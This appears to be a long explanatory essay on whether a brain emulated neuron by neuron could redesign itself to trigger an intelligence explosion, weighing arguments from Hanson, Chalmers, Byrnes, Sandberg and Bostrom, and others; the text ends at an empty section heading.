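# Whether a brain emulated neuron by neuron could improve its own design

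## What it means to copy a brain without understanding it

A whole-brain emulation would be software that reproduces the behaviour of one particular brain by modelling its cells and the connections between them. Writers also call it an upload or an em. Nobody has made one of a human brain, and the most advanced attempts involve roundworms, fruit flies and fish larvae. Neuroscientists would like to use one for experiments they cannot run on a patient. Some people hope for a backup copy of themselves. Economists and philosophers have asked what would become of a society in which anyone could copy a mind as easily as a file.

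An emulated mind might be unable to improve its own design, because its makers could build it without understanding how it works. Someone who designs a machine generally knows why each part is there. The makers of an emulation might know only how each part behaves, because they would have copied an arrangement that evolution produced and nobody has explained. At first, the emulated person would understand that arrangement no better than its makers do. Some writers conclude that such a mind could not set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. Others see several ways around the problem.

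### The three steps

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford University, is the standard description of the method. It divides the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model.

To scan a brain in enough detail, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope, destroying the brain in the process. Most of the workshop's participants thought the slices would have to be 50 nanometres thick and the images would have to resolve details of about 5 nanometres within each slice, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

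In the second step, software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and sorts the cells into types. This yields a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The software then has to attach numbers to the map, such as how strong each synapse is or how readily each cell fires.

To run the model, a computer stores the current state of every component and updates it in tiny time steps, using a rule for how that kind of component responds to incoming signals. A simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

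Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, draw the divisions a little differently and treat the recording of activity in living brains as a separate capability. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but very little of the chemistry that sets its strength, so modellers need recordings to supply the missing values and to check the finished model. The recordings add a good deal of work, but the knowledge involved is still knowledge of how parts behave.

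Sandberg and Bostrom also define the idea formally. A system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system *simulates* the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the first only if it also runs on the same rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom relax this requirement for them, so a good brain emulation need only behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise. For a brain, x is a very long list of the conditions of cells and synapses, and f is a large set of small local rules. The definition doesn't require anyone to know what any part of the list is for.

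Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory, or report that it had none, because it would contain whatever the brain contained.

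Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of "non-organicism" is that emulation requires understanding the brain's parts and how they interact, but not a total understanding of the brain. They add that researchers need some understanding of function to tell which data matter and to test whether the result is right. A project could make up for a limited understanding of function with more computing power. A coarse model, in which each block stands for a whole brain region, requires a deep understanding of what the region computes. A fine-grained model, at the level of ion channels or molecules, relies on better-understood science but needs far more computing power.

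The question of self-improvement arises only if the copy works, so we assume that the emulation thinks as its original did, with the same memories, skills and blind spots. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, we leave open whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gave a reason why these questions matter little here. He measured intelligence purely by what a system does, arguing that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life.

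### Hanson's comparison with porting software

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) argued that people could copy a mind they do not understand, and compared this to something programmers do routinely. He imagined researchers who do not know how the brain is organised on a large scale but can identify its small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and have a "good enough" model of how each kind of unit changes state as it interacts with its neighbours. He expected such models to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry work locally and because brain states survive small disturbances, though he allowed that the models might be hard to find. If researchers connected the models in the pattern of a real brain, the whole should behave as that brain did.

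Hanson compared copying a brain without understanding it to porting, which means moving a program to a new language or a new type of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it does its job, provided she knows the language its author used. Hanson compared artificial intelligence to writing a new program for the same job, which requires understanding how the job is done.

Hanson returned to the point after publishing *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for *Scientific American*'s blog network, the science writer Horgan asked him why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that explanation comes in degrees. Engineers would have to know how each type of brain cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels. This time he compared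 brain emulation to a computer emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one so that old software runs on it unchanged. Without an emulator, a programmer would have to watch the old software, guess how it works and write a replacement.

The comparison with computer emulation is logically sound, because people do reproduce the function of things they do not understand, but it is a poorer guide to how hard emulating a brain would be. Someone writing an emulator for an old computer can usually consult a specification of the processor, and engineers designed that processor so that its logic would not depend on the fine behaviour of its electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that computer emulators normally ignore the electronics. No one has a specification for the neuron, and no one designed it so that its function would be independent of its fine physical detail.

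A ported program also keeps all its bugs, and moving it to a new machine does not enable a programmer to fix bugs she could not fix on the old one.

### Two levels of understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of the brain is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They think it entirely possible to have all of the first kind of knowledge without any insight into how the parts produce intelligence. In this report, the first kind is *component-level understanding*, which means knowing how each kind of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. *Design-level understanding* means knowing how the parts together produce thinking, well enough to predict what a change would do.

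A small circuit shows the gap between copying a device and understanding it. Suppose a technician receives an unlabelled box containing an amplifier chip and two resistors, one of 1,000 ohms and one of 9,000. She tests the parts and finds that the resistors behave normally and the chip multiplies the voltage difference between its two inputs by 100,000. She notes which leg connects to which, buys identical parts and solders them in the same pattern. She fully understands each component, and her copy turns a signal of 0.1 volts into one of 1 volt, as the original did.

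Now a customer asks her to make it louder. The chip does the amplifying, so she installs one that is twice as powerful, but the output rises by only about one part in twenty thousand. She tries replacing both resistors with ones ten times as large, and the output doesn't change. An electronics engineer would have told her to keep the chip and halve the smaller resistor, which raises the output from 1 volt to 1.9. The resistors feed a fraction of the output back to the chip to oppose the input, and this feedback holds the circuit's total amplification very close to 1 + R₂/R₁, where R₁ is the smaller resistor and R₂ the larger. With the original parts, that is 10. The chip's own amplification hardly affects the total, as long as it is large. Testing either resistor alone would not reveal that the total depends on their ratio.

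The technician could also swap parts on a spare copy and keep whatever worked, which might take an afternoon with three parts, or she could study her copy until she worked out the principle. A mind that wants to improve itself could try similar methods, but a human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, and loudness is much easier to measure than intelligence.

### Speed gains and design gains

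The technician could have built a thousand copies of the circuit, or found a cheaper supplier for the parts, long before she understood the feedback. Such improvements require no knowledge of the design. For an emulation, they would include running on a faster computer, at lower cost, or in many copies at once. These are *speed gains*, which produce more of the same mind's work or produce it sooner. A *design gain* changes how the mind works so that it can solve problems it could not have solved before, even with more time.

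Writers disagree about whether running faster makes a system more intelligent. Chalmers assumes that intelligence and speed are independent, so a system that merely runs faster has not become smarter. Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), distinguish a faster clock from better mechanisms of thought and hold that either one increases intelligence, since human-level thinking would accomplish more at a thousand times the pace. They imagine an artificial scientist that goes from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. (A day at that pace contains about two years and nine months of thinking.) They also consider faster hardware the more dependable route, and suspect that better mechanisms may run into limits that nobody yet understands.

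Whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence is partly a question of definition, but the computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, showed that it also raises a real difficulty. If a whole virtual world runs faster, including its inhabitants, they notice nothing and make the same decisions. If only one inhabitant runs faster, she has longer to think about each thing she observes and should make better decisions, at least until she has learned all she can from the information available. In noughts and crosses, extra time doesn't help a player who already has the perfect strategy. Hutter thought it hard to draw a clean line between speed and intelligence, but he was sure that they differ: "Humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs".

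A dog given a thousand years would not learn algebra, so what separates it from a schoolchild is a matter of design. The distinction between speed and design is less clear for people, because a person given a thousand extra years would keep learning and might learn how brains work. Greater speed can therefore lead to a better design, even though it is not itself a design improvement. Much of the disagreement about emulations concerns how often this would happen.

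### Good's intelligence explosion

The distinction matters because of an argument by the statistician Good (1965) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

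Later writers say this process is driven by recursive self-improvement, meaning that each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. Increases in speed can also lead to further increases. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that human-level machines need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that they move onto the faster computers after each doubling. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. If physics imposed no limit, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. The machines need not become any more intelligent along the way. Chalmers therefore treats the intelligence and speed explosions as logically independent, though he thinks they would work well together.

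Good wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, to design an ultraintelligent machine. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, though he doubted that anyone would raise the money. Such an emulation would start out equal to one human being, well short of ultraintelligent, and its makers might still lack the understanding that Good thought design required. Loosemore and Goertzel name one absolute prerequisite for an intelligence explosion, which is that the machine be smart enough to understand its own design. They think a human-level machine would meet it because at least some humans would understand how such a machine works, but perhaps nobody would understand how an emulation works.

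## The argument that an emulation could not redesign itself

The argument that an emulation could not redesign itself draws on several writers, most of whom reject its conclusion. Its main principle comes from Loosemore and Goertzel, who say that a machine must understand its own design before an intelligence explosion can begin. They think the machine would need well above average ability, and that one fit only to be "a general household factotum" would change little. In their view, the explosion begins when an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with every form of intelligence that people have, is qualified to work in an AGI research laboratory.

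Loosemore and Goertzel mention whole-brain emulation only in passing and do not apply their condition to it, though doing so takes only a short inference. They expect the machine to understand itself because some people understand it, and that reason does not apply to a machine copied from a brain that nobody understands.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argued that a digital mind with access to its source code could rewrite itself, but would have to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes were sensible. Programmers can build an AI to be easy to understand, and it might be able to read its own design documents. The brain evolved, so it has no such documents. Sotala thought that self-improvement might be harder for uploads, or emulated brains, especially if uploading became possible before anyone fully understood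 the brain, though he added that an upload could try out changes on copies of itself. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, said more bluntly that an upload will have more trouble improving itself than an AI would because it can't easily understand its own code.

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) described what an emulation's code might look like. If its makers had copied a brain without understanding how it works, the code would list each neuron by number, along with its properties, its connections and the type of each synapse. If they had first worked out how brains function, the code would resemble an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with labels such as "value function" and "prediction error vector". Only the person's memories, beliefs and desires would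 still be stored as huge tables of illegible numbers.

Byrnes called the merely copied version a "binary blob". It would run, but random changes would mostly just break it. He would welcome such a blob, because people could run many fast copies of somebody clever and kind, and nobody could turn them into anything more powerful. With a labelled program, he expected experimenters to try a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or to replace a person's natural drives with a single drive to maximise a share price. He agrees that a copy without an explanation would be hard to improve, but he doubts that anyone could make such a copy.

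### The five premises

Together these points make an argument with five premises:

1. People can copy a brain into software before anyone understands how it produces thought.
2. The emulation starts with no more design-level understanding of itself than its makers have.
3. It will not soon gain much more.
4. Improving a mind's design requires design-level understanding of that mind.
5. Improvements that do not require such understanding are not enough to start an intelligence explosion.

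The conclusion is that an emulation made in this way will not soon start an intelligence explosion by improving itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 2 and 3 imply a period in which the emulation lacks design-level understanding. Premise 4 rules out design gains during that period. That leaves speed gains and other gains that require no understanding, and by premise 5 those are not enough. Premise 1 ensures that the argument applies to at least some emulations. If it were false, every emulation would come with an explanation of how it works.

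Critics attack different premises. Byrnes rejects premise 1 because he thinks modellers would have to work out what the brain's parts are for before they could get a copy to behave correctly. Hanson defends that premise with a comparison to porting software. Premise 2 has few opponents. An emulation of a leading neuroscientist would know what she knew, but nobody has learned how brains work just by having one. People who reject premise 3 expect an emulation to learn quickly because it could inspect all its own neurons. Testing changes on copies, as Sotala suggests, would refute premise 4 if it worked. Loosemore and Goertzel reject premise 5 because they consider a faster clock sufficient.

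The premises also affect one another. The plausibility of premise 3 depends on whether "soon" is measured in the emulation's time or ours. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. Anyone who concedes large speed gains therefore has to claim that centuries of concentrated study would not be enough to understand the brain, or that most of the work consists of waiting for slow experiments. Slow experiments are less of an obstacle here than in ordinary neuroscience, because researchers could run many of them on the emulation, at its speed.

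Another difficulty is that understanding comes in degrees. The technician with the amplifier needed to know only that halving the smaller resistor would nearly double the output, and nothing about the inside of the chip. Her case would refute premise 4 if the premise meant that nobody can improve a design without understanding all of it. The premise is much more plausible if it means only that a designer must be able to predict the effect of the particular change she is making. But then premise 3 has to rule out even a little understanding of the brain, which is a strong claim.

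A defender's best reply is that partial understanding would produce only isolated gains. An intelligence explosion needs recursive self-improvement, and a designer who understands only one part of a system soon runs out of changes whose effects she can predict. This reply makes the argument more modest, because it concedes that an emulation might improve itself a little before stalling.

### Whether a mind could ever contain a model of itself

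The claim that a mind will not understand itself soon is a forecast about the pace of research, and better tools could prove it wrong. Some people make the stronger claim that a mind could *never* understand itself. If such understanding were impossible in principle, that would establish premise 3 without any evidence from neuroscience.

*Ask LW*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a version of this argument that the original poster had heard from a religious friend. The friend argued that a physical system cannot fully understand itself, because it would have to use some of its own resources to do so.

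Simple arithmetic supports something close to this. A memory of N binary digits can be in any of 2ᴺ states, so an exact record of its current state takes all N digits and leaves no room for thinking about the record. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, similarly argue that no finite program text can contain an exact copy of itself as a part, because a part is always shorter than the whole. A mind therefore cannot hold a complete, up-to-date copy of itself inside itself.

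But understanding something rarely involves duplicating it. One participant in *Ask LW* gave the example of a gas. Nobody could track the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air, yet the gas law pV = nRT predicts how much the pressure will rise if someone heats the container. The participant thought most people would see more understanding in the law than in a complete simulation. An emulation would be something like a complete simulation of a brain, without an equivalent of the gas law.

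In another LessWrong discussion, *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, one participant gave a different argument for "never", claiming that understanding a system is always more complex than the thoughts the system produces, or the system could not have produced them. Somebody replied with the Tower of Hanoi, which shows that people can understand a process far too long for them to carry out. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A child can learn the complete method, but with 64 discs the solution takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

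The participant who mentioned gas laws admitted that nobody knows whether the brain has any equivalent. Byrnes offers one reason to expect a manageable summary. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body, so he estimates that the brain has at most hundreds or low thousands of distinct functional components. If he is right, a large research effort could plausibly describe them all. A lifetime of learning adds vastly more detail, but a scientist could understand how a brain learns without examining everything it has learned.

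An emulation would not have to keep this understanding in its head, either. People work through long equations on paper, a line at a time, and an emulation could store its notes, and the whole file that describes it, outside its simulated brain. Storage alone would not be enough, because reading a hundred trillion connections at one per second would take about three million years. The emulation would also need software to search the file and condense the results, and other minds to share the work.

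Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considered whether any kind of mind could keep improving without limit, and he took the case against it seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. People have not shown runaway self-improvement either. Early AI programs designed to extend their own abilities stopped making progress, and many researchers came to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Perhaps human minds are as poorly equipped to redesign a brain as chimpanzees are to build an AI.

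Hall based his answer on the scientific community. A single researcher learns slowly, grows old and dies, but Hall saw no upper limit on what science as a whole could learn in the long run. Science has already taken people well beyond the ideas that come naturally to them. For instance, nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, but people can learn to represent one and predict its properties. Hall reasoned that if engineers can build one human-level mind, they can build a community of them.

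Copies of a single person would make a poor scientific community, though. Hall worried that one individual, even with unlimited time, might become too set in his ways to make further progress. He noted that science often depends on mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodox view. A thousand copies of one neuroscientist would begin with the same blind spots, so a project would do better to emulate many different people. Hall also thought that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and so would begin more slowly than some people feared. His analysis counts against the claim that an emulation could never redesign itself, but gives some support to the claim that it could not do so soon.

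An emulation can improve itself with notes, tools and colleagues without having to understand the whole enlarged system, which is harder to understand than the original mind. It can study a paused copy of itself, and it needs to understand only the paused brain, not the notes it makes along the way. Most of what it learns will apply to its own brain too, because the two began as the same file. *Ask LW* instead accepts an endless regress and describes a "co-brain" large enough to perceive everything in the original brain, then another to perceive the co-brain, and so on.

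### What Kleene's recursion theorem adds

Computer scientists have a precise answer to the suspicion that self-description is impossible. A program that prints its own text seems to need a complete quotation of itself, which would have to include the quotation, and so on forever. An English instruction illustrates the way out:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

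Anyone who obeys this instruction will write an exact copy of it. The quotation covers only half of the text, but the reader uses it twice and so produces both halves. Programmers call a program that works this way a quine. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same method in his design for a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine carries a tape that describes everything except the tape. It follows the instructions on the tape to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy.

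The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do much more with their own text than print it. Let [p](q, d) stand for the output of a program p when someone gives it the text of a program q and some data d. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that for every such p there is a program p\* for which

[p\*](d) = [p](p\*, d)

whatever the data. In other words, p\* does to its own text whatever p would do to it, and nobody has to supply the text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives two simple examples. If p just returns the text it receives, p\* prints itself. If p compares the text with the data, p\* can recognise itself, answering 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise.

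Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that revises itself. They combine a simulator, which runs a given program for a limited number of steps, with an evaluator that scores the run and a modifier that rewrites the program based on the score. By the theorem, some program applies this whole procedure to itself. Without the step limit, simulating a program that never stops would never finish.

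The theorem therefore shows that self-reference is not itself a barrier, but a complete self-description does not guarantee understanding. A quine, for example, prints its own complete source code without understanding any of it. An emulation that could open its own file would also have a complete specification of itself, and could still lack an understanding of how its design works.

The opening post of *The first AI probably won't be very smart* made a related point about DNA. Anyone can buy a readout of their own genome, but nobody has used one to become superintelligent. Somebody replied that people lack "write access", since they can read their genes but cannot edit their brains, and that DNA contains the instructions for building a brain rather than the program the brain runs. An emulation would probably have write access, and its file would describe the brain itself, but that file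 could still be as hard to interpret as a genome.

Zhang and colleagues show that self-modification requires little understanding in principle. They prove that a program of their type can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. In the proof, the program works through every possible text in order and accepts each one without evaluating it. An improved version of the program is somewhere on the list, but the procedure does not identify it, and the list is far too long to work through in practice. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ texts of just 300 binary digits, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. The result refutes the claim that an emulation could never redesign itself, but not the claim that it could not do so soon.

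Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it performs above a given standard. Human programmers and an AI with perfect design documents face the same limit as an emulation trying to identify improvements. They can still write better programs, because they have to judge only the particular changes they are considering and can often do so by testing.

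The same paper contains a conjecture much closer to premise 4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that no system can keep improving itself without outside help unless it has a faithful model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. Having such a model is nearly the same as having design-level understanding. They prove only the weaker claim that, in their formal setting, a system that can make any specified change to its own text must be able to produce that text in full. An emulation with access to its file could do that from its first day, so the proof gives no reason to think it would also need to understand the file.

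### Bishop's objection

The futurist Peter Bishop (2012) challenged the prerequisite in a commentary on the book version of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay. He wrote that people do not understand their own design today and may still not understand it after they have created an AGI. If they can create a mind without understanding themselves, he argued, that mind should not have to understand itself either. He added that an AGI might have a completely different design from a human brain, such as a large neural network, in which case even its makers would not know how it reached its judgements.

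Bishop is right that understanding oneself is different from understanding what one is building. An engineer can design racing engines without knowing how her own brain works. Similarly, an emulation with no insight into its own neurons might help to design a new kind of AI, and that AI might start an intelligence explosion. Someone who holds the five premises can accept this, because the conclusion they support is about an emulation improving itself. In Bishop's scenario, the emulation contributes labour, as any human researcher would, and the explosion depends on the design of the new AI.

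Bishop's objection is less effective against premise 4, which concerns making a *better* mind. Copying a brain would show that people can make a mind without understanding it, but each copy would be only as capable as the original. To refute premise 4, Bishop would need a case in which somebody improved a mind without understanding how it worked. Neural networks may provide one, since engineers improve them by training and often cannot explain the result.

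The difficulty of understanding neural networks also gives his opponents some help. Bishop overstated that difficulty when he called it "literally impossible" to understand why a network makes the judgements it does. If he were right, an emulated brain, itself an enormous network, would have little hope of understanding its own judgements, and premise 3 would be secure. But Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers found features inside language models that distinguish the people and things a model has information about from those it doesn't. Altering those features changed how often the model gave made-up answers.

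## The view that emulated minds stay human until brain science catches up

Chalmers and Hanson both accept that copying brains would not by itself produce minds cleverer than the people copied. Chalmers expects this obstacle to last decades at most, because emulated researchers would soon help find another way of making better minds. Hanson describes an economy of emulations whose minds stay recognisably human for what many of them would experience as a thousand years or more.

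### Chalmers's extendible methods

Chalmers divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He expects AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something like a nuclear war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

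Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue that people will build human-level AI. If the brain is a machine and people will one day be able to emulate it closely, then human-level AI is coming even if nobody works out how to write it from scratch. But emulation makes it harder to defend his next claim, the extension premise, that once there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (AI of greater than human level).

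His defence depends on an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If such a method produces the first AI, AI+ follows almost by definition, because somebody improves the method and uses it again. So he has to show that the first AI will come from such a method.

Machine learning seems to qualify, since a team that has trained a human-level system can then improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers thinks the same of ordinary programming and of artificial evolution, which breeds programs by variation and selection. His example of a method that may not qualify is biological reproduction, because getting better at it would not necessarily produce more intelligent children. He allows that genetic engineering might change this.

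An early, inaccurate emulation might be confused or forgetful. Finer scans and better neuron models would make it cleverer, but only until it thought as well as the original. Similarly, a better microphone captures more of what a pianist played but doesn't correct her wrong notes.

Chalmers agrees that emulation is not enough by itself, but he suggests several ways round the problem. Emulations running on fast hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. Somebody might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent. Or researchers might learn enough about thinking from brain simulations to build something better. He therefore relaxes his requirement so that the first AI may come from a method that is not extendible, as long as that method soon leads to one that is, as he thinks emulation probably would.

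Some of these suggestions count more than others against the five-premise argument. Its defenders deny that anyone would know how to improve an emulated brain, so merely mentioning the possibility does not answer them. If fast emulations did the research, the defenders' conclusion could still be true, but it would matter much less, as in Bishop's scenario. Only the suggestion about learning from simulations directly contradicts a premise, because it implies that an emulation could soon understand its own design.

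In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system with more than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could come first, without much theory, and that the theory could come later, once researchers could experiment easily on the emulation. He added that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the brain's, in which case nobody would need the self-knowledge.

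Another commentator, Drew McDermott, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, enough to get from AI to AI+. For improvements beyond AI+, he relies on his proportionality thesis that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

Emulations might need only a very small extension to reach AI+. A copy of one of the cleverest people alive would start just short of it, so a slight improvement in design would be enough. But reaching AI+ by such a small step would be only weak evidence that the improved mind could find further improvements.

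### An economy of little-changed minds

When Hanson wrote about uploads in 1994, he assumed that brain science would advance slowly compared with other technology. He argued that people who did not understand the brain could not modify it much, so they would have much the same motives and abilities inside, whatever they attached to themselves on the outside. He noted that evolution has worked in a similar way, mostly leaving old, complex brain systems alone and wrapping new modules around them.

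Society could still change enormously, because people would be able to copy minds. Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having duplicates. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she has reason to keep agreeing, and each new copy pushes wages down. Hanson thought that if even a few uploads reasoned like this, lawyers' wages would quickly fall to about the lowest that any one of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers might then be copies of the same woman.

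Hanson extended this account in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation once technicians have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Copies of the thousand most productive people, whom he compares to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, would earn most of the wages. The average worker would be far more capable than the average person today, mainly because employers had chosen whom to copy. This selection raises the average but does not produce a mind cleverer than the best of the originals.

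Hanson expects the brain to remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of adjustments, which he calls tweaks. Tweaks might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, or weaken an inclination such as the interest in art, sex or parenthood, but he thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those that people share with most other mammals.

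A tweak such as enlarging a brain region could improve the design even if whoever made it had no theory of thought. Hanson's view therefore rests on a weaker claim than premise 4, namely that useful tweaks would run out before they added up to a different kind of mind.

Bostrom (2014) considered a similar outcome in *Superintelligence*. He suggested that emulations might surpass humanity only in speed and numbers, without achieving what he called "quality superintelligence".

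### When the age of emulations would end

In 1994 Hanson named two developments that could end the upload era. Human-level AI might become cheap enough to compete with uploads for work, or people might learn enough about the high-level organisation of their brains to modify them substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of a mind to work separately. He would not predict much beyond that point. In the interview with Horgan, he said the age of em would last until the economy changed again "to something new, I know not what".

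Bostrom warned that even if emulations arrived safely, a second transition, from emulations to AI, would still be dangerous. He considered AI ultimately the more powerful technology. Hanson's later post *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a more gradual contest in which, once minds run on artificial hardware, the "code" found in brains and the code that people write will compete on fairly equal terms, and system designers will have to choose between them for each role.

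In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that AI research would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived, leaving a substantial period of high demand for emulated workers. That estimate now looks badly out of date. AI has advanced very quickly since 2016, while the emulation of a human brain still seems distant, so emulations may never have an economy to themselves. But Hanson's reasons for thinking their minds would be hard to change do not depend on which technology comes first.

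Economic growth has sped up with each new era, from foraging to farming to industry. Hanson extrapolated from this pattern to an emulation economy that would double in less than a month and last only a calendar year or two before something else replaced it. But he also expected a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human being, so two years would feel like two thousand. He had remarked in 1994 that fast uploads would tell the history of such a period from their own point of view and would care little how much calendar time had passed.

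Hanson believes that minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so an emulation with a few centuries of experience could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Research would therefore pass from one generation of copies to the next, as it does among people, and the newcomers would have to learn what their predecessors knew.

He based his figure of a year or two on the growth of past economies, not on an estimate of how hard the brain is to understand, so it cannot show that two thousand years of study would be too few.

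### Whether a brain resembles undocumented software

Hanson compared the brain with old software to explain why people would find it so hard to rework. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), an exchange on a mailing list, he asked readers to imagine being given dozens of financial programs written decades ago. The programs do similar jobs, but each is "spaghetti code", so tangled that a change in one place may cause trouble somewhere else. The readers also get only the object code, which the machine executes, and not the source code, which the programmers wrote and could annotate. Hanson thought it would be very hard to work out from these examples how to write a clean, generic financial system, and just as hard to work out a generic mind from a collection of scanned brains.

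Rafal Smigrodzki, who was arguing with him on the list, thought the comparison failed. Programs vary widely in language and structure, whereas emulations would be minor variations on a single design. A brain has no programmer's comments, but scientific disciplines describe it at many levels, and Smigrodzki assumed that they would have advanced enormously by the time anyone could emulate a brain. Brains also organise themselves. A relatively small set of principles, acting on the input a person receives, builds the vast detail of that person's memories, so an engineer would need to understand only the principles.

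Smigrodzki also argued that the brain is modular, with fairly separate parts that do separate jobs. He cited brain-machine interfaces, in which researchers use a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software to bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and still move a limb. He reasoned that if such crude equipment can isolate a function, an emulation with access to the state of every cell should be able to do far more.

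Hanson replied that plenty of software learns from data too, and that dozens of old statistical programs would be as hard to untangle as the financial ones. He said nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software, whether all their parts are written in the same "language", or whether a few principles are enough to make a brain work without masses of other detail. He thought it "wishful thinking" to call the brain a different type of software and conclude that it must be vastly easier to modify.

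Hanson makes the stronger argument about electrodes. The interface shows that engineers have found one convenient boundary, between the brain's commands for a movement and the machinery that carries them out. There may be no such boundary between the parts of a brain that produce a mathematical proof. Hanson could also have objected to Smigrodzki's assumption about future neuroscience, since the question is what happens if emulations arrive while the brain is still largely unexplained.

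Smigrodzki's point about learning is stronger, and Byrnes's estimate of the number of components in a brain supports it. Hanson's example of statistical programs does not fully rebut it, because an old learning program, though it may be unreadable, can be far shorter than the tables of numbers it has learned.

Hanson also appealed to "software rot", the tendency of old programs to become harder to change as programmers keep altering them. He said programmers try to restore such systems by reorganising the code, but this is very hard and has had only limited success. Lemire (2015) had already challenged this idea on his blog, complaining that Hanson offered no mechanism for it. His counterexample was the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. More than 14,000 programmers had contributed to its 20 million lines of code, far more than any one of them could remember, and it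 was still growing by millions of lines a year. Lemire partly credited modularity, in which separate pieces of code handle separate tasks.

Programmers improve Linux even though none of them understands the whole system, so an emulation might need to understand only the part of its brain that it wanted to change. But the people who built Linux chose where to divide it, and they can read the source code. The brain evolved under no pressure to be divided in places that would be convenient for an engineer.

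Hanson sometimes writes as if the brain divides conveniently into parts. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias quotes his suggestion that people could "probably go far" by taking an emulation that can do a job and discarding the brain modules it doesn't need. This is in some tension with his doubts about modularity, though removing a part is easier than improving one, because the experimenter only has to check that the emulation still does its job. Such a cut might reduce the computing needed to run the emulation, but the only gain would be in speed.

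### How fast emulated researchers would learn

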